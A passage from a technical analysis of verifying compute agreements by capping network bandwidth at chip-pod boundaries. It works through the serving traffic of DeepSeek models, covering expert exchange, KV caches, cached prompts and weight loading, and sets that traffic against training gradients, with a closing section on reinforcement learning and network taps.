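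A verifier that raises its alarm threshold gets fewer false alarms but misses more training. The right threshold depends partly on what happens after an alarm. Thirty false alarms may be tolerable if the verifier's next step is to question the operator, but not if an inspector has to read confidential code each time.

Continuous monitoring would produce more false alarms. At Kimpson's rate of one in 8.8 hours, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 700 and 150,000 a day. To narrow this range, researchers would have to record thousands of GPU-hours of permitted work.

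## One serving cluster measured at four boundaries

Capping bandwidth instead of classifying workloads avoids the false alarms only if ordinary serving stays under the cap. For a large mixture-of-experts model, that depends mostly on which chips share a pod. In a cluster with DeepSeek's published layout and speeds for V3 and R1, a meter records about 700 GB/s or about 2 MB/s, depending on where the verifier puts it.

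The cluster has one 144-chip decode unit and four 32-chip prefill units, for a total of 272 H800s in 34 nodes. DeepSeek's services read about 3.6 tokens for every token they generated, so a decode unit that generates 266,400 tokens per second needs 964,000 input tokens per second. At DeepSeek's average prefill speed, that keeps 3.3 of the four prefill units busy and leaves about 18% of the prefill capacity idle.

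For comparison, Scher and Thiergart calculated that a 128-chip pod training Llama 3.1 405B sends out 131 GB/s of gradients. A smaller group of those chips would send its share of that, and a larger one could add up its gradients internally and still send 131 GB/s. Estimates for a whole copy of DeepSeek's model are almost the same, at 135 GB/s for V3's actual training and 134 GB/s for R1 under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's assumptions. The agreement is partly coincidence, because the step times and number formats differ.

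### From the node to the pod

The table gives traffic in the busier direction, in GB/s. It counts each token of text as a 17-bit number and assumes that every prompt's full KV cache goes to the decode unit. The last column is the total divided by Lucid Computing's cap of 1 Gb/s.

| Boundary | Expert exchange | KV caches | Tokens | Total | Llama's gradients | Total ÷ 1 Gb/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
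| One decode node (8 chips) | 139 | 3.8 | 0.00003 | 143 | 8 | 1,100 |
| One prefill node (8 chips) | 121 | 5.2 | 0.0002 | 126 | 8 | 1,000 |
| Half a decode unit (72 chips) | 665 | 34 | 0.0003 | 699 | 74 | 5,600 |
| One prefill unit (32 chips) | 0 | 21 | 0.0006 | 21 | 33 | 170 |
| One decode unit (144 chips) | 0 | 68 | 0.0006 | 68 | 131 | 540 |
| Pod with both phases (272 chips) | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 131 | 0.016 |

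At the edge of a node, serving sends over 15 times as much data as exchanging Llama's gradients would. A node training V3 would send about 140 GB/s, almost the same as a decode node.

A 72-chip group, the size of one NVL72 rack, does worse because it cuts the decode unit in half. On average, half of each token's eight experts are on the other side. A better exchange could send each vector across once and let the other side distribute it. Liu gives the expected number of different groups that a token's $k$ experts occupy when the experts are spread evenly over $n$ groups:

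$$r=n\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\right)$$

With two groups and eight experts, $r$ is 1.99, so nearly every token needs the other half of the unit. Sending one copy instead of four reduces the expert exchange from 665 to about 166 GB/s, which is still more than Llama's gradient traffic. For prefill, a 72-chip group fits two whole units and one extra node. If that node belongs to a third unit, its expert exchange alone adds 121 GB/s.

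When the boundary encloses a complete unit, the expert exchange no longer crosses it, but the caches still do. At the edge of the pod, the caches no longer cross either. Prompts come in at 2.0 MB/s and answers leave at 0.6 MB/s, while the nodes inside exchange about 4 TB/s.

The pod is well under Lucid's limit. Its incoming text is twice Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB/s and 16 times Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mb/s, although both pairs meant their limits for smaller groups of chips. If Scher and Thiergart's limit were scaled up from 128 chips to the pod's 272, the uncompressed text would still be about eight times the limit.

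The format of the answers affects this result. At the 250 bytes per token that Cankaya assumes for streamed text, the pod would send out 67 MB/s, about half of Lucid's cap. Llama's gradient traffic would then be about 2,000 times the pod's traffic, compared with 64,000 times for bare tokens. Both ratios are much smaller than the original 1.5 million, but they are large enough for a cap to separate training from serving.

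### Caches beside gradients

For an operator who separates prefill from decode, the relevant comparison may be between gradients and KV caches, rather than between gradients and text as in the original proposal. The cluster's four prefill units, which would fill one of Scher and Thiergart's pods, send out up to 83 GB/s of caches, or 63% of the 131 GB/s figure for gradients.

A cap on traffic volume can't separate cache transfers from gradient exchange when the two differ by a factor of 1.6. Any limit high enough for the caches would slow the gradient exchange only slightly, and a training method that exchanged gradients half as often would stay under it. Direction would still distinguish them, since gradients go both ways and caches mostly go one way, but a volume cap doesn't account for direction unless the verifier sets separate limits for incoming and outgoing data.

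If only the caches for newly processed tokens had to move, the 83 GB/s would fall to 36 GB/s. In an LMSYS benchmark on H100s, LMSYS's software processed 52,300 input tokens per second per node with 2,000-token prompts. At that rate, 128 chips would send out 59 GB/s if they sent a cache for every token, which is between the two figures.

### A smaller cache per token

Models with larger caches don't necessarily produce more cache traffic, because they may also take longer to process each token. Zhao and colleagues report that training on one token takes 250 billion operations for V3, 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-weight Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. If prefill times have the same ratios and the chips run equally efficiently, Llama produces cache traffic at a lower rate than V3, despite its larger cache.

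For models measured on H200s, *Prefill-as-a-Service* gives a simple way to scale up. A cluster of $N$ chips, with $P$ chips per copy of the model, needs outgoing bandwidth of

$$B_{\text{out}}\approx\frac{N}{P}\,\Phi(L)$$

where $\Phi(L)$ is the KV throughput of one copy at the average prompt length $L$. With 128 chips and eight per copy, the factor is 16.

| Model | Caches leaving 128 prefill chips | Basis |
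|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 245 GB/s | scaled from DeepSeek's service |
| MiniMax-M2.5, 32,000-token prompts | 120 GB/s | measured KV throughput × 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83 GB/s | DeepSeek's service |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62 GB/s | scaled from DeepSeek's service |
| Ring-2.5-1T, 128,000-token prompts | 2.9 GB/s | measured KV throughput × 16 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, 1,000-token prompts | 1.6 GB/s | measured KV throughput × 16 |
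| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 to 5 GB/s | scaled from DeepSeek's service |

Small differences between the measured and scaled rows mean little, because the measured rows use fresh prompts while the scaled rows assume DeepSeek's share of cached tokens.

The last model, from September 2026, has the smallest cache per token of any DeepSeek model. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the part of its cache that grows with the context takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's and 1/79 of V3's. Several layers share one set of cache entries, and the main entries use about half a byte per number. At V3's prefill speed, 128 prefill chips would send out only 1 GB/s of cache data.

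But the new model also reads faster. Its 40 layers form two halves, and prefill runs nearly all the prompt through the first half only. The second half gets its long-range cache directly from the first half's output. Each prompt token therefore uses 8 billion weights, compared with V3's 37 billion. If reading speed rises in proportion, the traffic is nearer 5 GB/s. (Both figures leave out a small cache of recent tokens, which doesn't grow with the prompt.)

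Smaller caches make it much easier to tell serving from training between prefill and decode, but even 1 GB/s is eight times Lucid's cap.

V4.1-Flash also adds traffic from table lookups. Its lookup tables hold 196 billion weights, and it can fetch the entries for short sequences of tokens over the network from other machines' main memory. The published dimensions imply that each token needs about 12 KB of entries, nearly 14 times its share of the growing cache. With the example cluster's number of requests, the lookups would come to about 8.5 GB/s. A pod for this model would have to hold the tables as well as the chips.

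### More cached prompts

Cache hits reduce the work of prefill but not necessarily the data it sends. DeepSeek's prefill nodes compute about 32,200 new tokens per second each and take the rest from stored caches. Suppose that speed stays the same and a share $h$ of the input is already cached. If the decode chips still need the complete cache every time, 128 prefill chips send out

$$\frac{36\ \text{GB/s}}{1-h}$$

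| Share of input already cached | Complete caches | New parts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 GB/s | 36 GB/s |
| 56% (DeepSeek) | 83 GB/s | 36 GB/s |
| 72% | 131 GB/s | 36 GB/s |
| 90% | 362 GB/s | 36 GB/s |

Cache traffic therefore exceeds Llama's gradient traffic once about 72% of the input is already cached. Shares this high are common for agents that resend a long context with every turn. The formula overstates the traffic when the cached share is very high, because new tokens still take time to attend to the long cached context. If an operator keeps each conversation on the same decode chips, traffic stays close to the figures in the right-hand column.

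### A few chips too many

Changing the size of the decode unit has a more abrupt effect. In the next table, a 72-chip group is part of a larger decode unit, and each chip exchanges as much data with the experts as in DeepSeek's service.

| Decode unit | Share of experts outside the group | Expert exchange across the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| up to 72 chips | 0% | 0 |
| 80 chips | 10% | 133 GB/s |
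| 96 chips | 25% | 332 GB/s |
| 144 chips | 50% | 665 GB/s |
| 320 chips | 78% | 1,030 GB/s |

A unit just eight chips too large for its pod would send as much data across the pod's boundary as a Llama pod does in training, so an inspector can't allow for this by raising the cap a little. Either the pod has to be large enough to hold the unit, or the operator has to choose a smaller unit.

Smaller serving units are now realistic. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network, not far below V3, yet the Vera Rubin layout that Artificial Analysis lists for it runs both prefill and decode on eight chips. Nine such sets would fit in a 72-chip rack, and only text would have to leave the rack.

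Faster chips also produce more text. CoreWeave, a cloud company, generated 441,740 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1 on 68 chips of one NVL72 rack. At 17 bits per token, the answers take up 0.94 MB/s, just under Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit before counting prompts. At 250 bytes per token, they take up 110 MB/s, or 88% of Lucid's cap.

### What a self-contained pod costs

A pod that holds both prefill and decode can be large enough to train the model it serves. The 272 H800s in the example have enough memory to train a model with about 1.1 trillion weights, and at DeepSeek's efficiency they could repeat V3's pre-training in 1.1 years. An operator might ask for ten prefill units and three decode units to match DeepSeek's ratio of prefill to decode more closely, and those 752 chips could do the same training in about five months. The eight-chip layout largely avoids this problem, so an inspector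 has good reason to ask whether an operator needs units as large as DeepSeek's were in 2025.

The operator also loses some freedom to rebalance chips. The right ratio of prefill to decode depends on the requests and the hardware. DeepSeek's service used about three prefill nodes for every four decode nodes. For a different model with prompts averaging 27,000 tokens, *Prefill-as-a-Service* calculates that 96 H20s work best with three prefill nodes for every decode node. The operator can reassign nodes within a pod as demand changes, but can't use nodes from a neighboring pod. If the example pod received only prompts with nothing cached, it would need 30 prefill nodes to keep the decode unit at its usual speed. It has 16, so the decode unit would run at about half that speed.

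Stored caches also have to stay inside the pod. If the disks were outside, loading the cached 56% of the input would bring 38 GB/s across the boundary, which would defeat its purpose. Storing one day's newly computed prompt caches would take about 2.6 PB, or 75 TB per node. At V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token, those caches would take about 32 TB for the whole pod.

Each pod can then use only its own caches. *Prefill-as-a-Service* compares the caches in all clusters when bandwidth is plentiful and moves one if that saves work. With capped pods, the scheduler would have to send each conversation back to the pod where it started or accept fewer cache hits. In the worst case, with no hits, DeepSeek would have needed about 219 prefill nodes instead of 96, raising the service's total node count by 54%. Good routing should avoid most of that increase, because many hits come from earlier turns of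 the same conversation or from instructions that every pod can store.

Conversations already in progress can be moved to another pod fairly easily by sending their text and rebuilding the caches there. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of DeepSeek's own statistics, gives an average context of 4,989 tokens per generated token. At that average, the caches in a full decode unit take up about 4.4 TB and would take ten hours to send through Lucid's cap. The text behind them is only about 134 MB and would take a second or so. Four prefill units in the other pod could then rebuild the caches in roughly two minutes if they did nothing else.

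New weights also have to enter the pod. At one byte per weight, V3 is 671 GB. Sending the weights takes 13 seconds at 400 Gb/s, 1.5 hours at Lucid's cap, eight days at 1 MB/s and 62 days at 1 Mb/s. Only one copy has to enter, because the units can pass it on inside the pod, and a copy on local disks would allow restarts without another transfer. If the operator loaded a new version every 48 hours, as often as Scher and Thiergart's switch might open, the weights would average 3.9 MB/s. That is nearly twice the traffic from prompts, so a verifier who looked only at the total over several days would see mostly weights.

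DeepSeek would find it harder to keep lending idle nodes to research and training at night. The nodes in a capped pod could still run small jobs, but they couldn't join a larger job unless an inspector opened the connection. The inspector would then have to find out what the chips did while the connection was open.

### Reinforcement learning

A pod of this kind can match serving on every measure of traffic and still be helping to train a model. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating answers for the training stage to learn from. DeepSeek uses the same software to generate these answers and to serve users, and the module in V4.1-Flash that drafts several tokens ahead speeds up both. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a further stage in which specialist models assess text that the new model has written. Like generating answers, this assessment involves no backward pass.

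At the edge of the pod, the main difference is how often new weights arrive. A cap would delay those weights (by 1.5 hours per update for V3 at Lucid's limit) but wouldn't slow text generation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether interconnect limits would prevent reinforcement learning.

The pod is complying if the agreement restricts only the computation that updates weights, but it may be breaking the agreement if all the computation that goes into a new model is restricted, even though a classifier correctly labels it as serving. Measuring the volume of text can't show whether the pod is contributing to a new model, because the same text could go to a customer or to a training cluster.

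To find out where the text goes, a verifier would need records of its content or destination. Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the data, are one option. Cankaya estimates that installing them at a data center's connection to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price, and installing them on the optical links between chips inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%.
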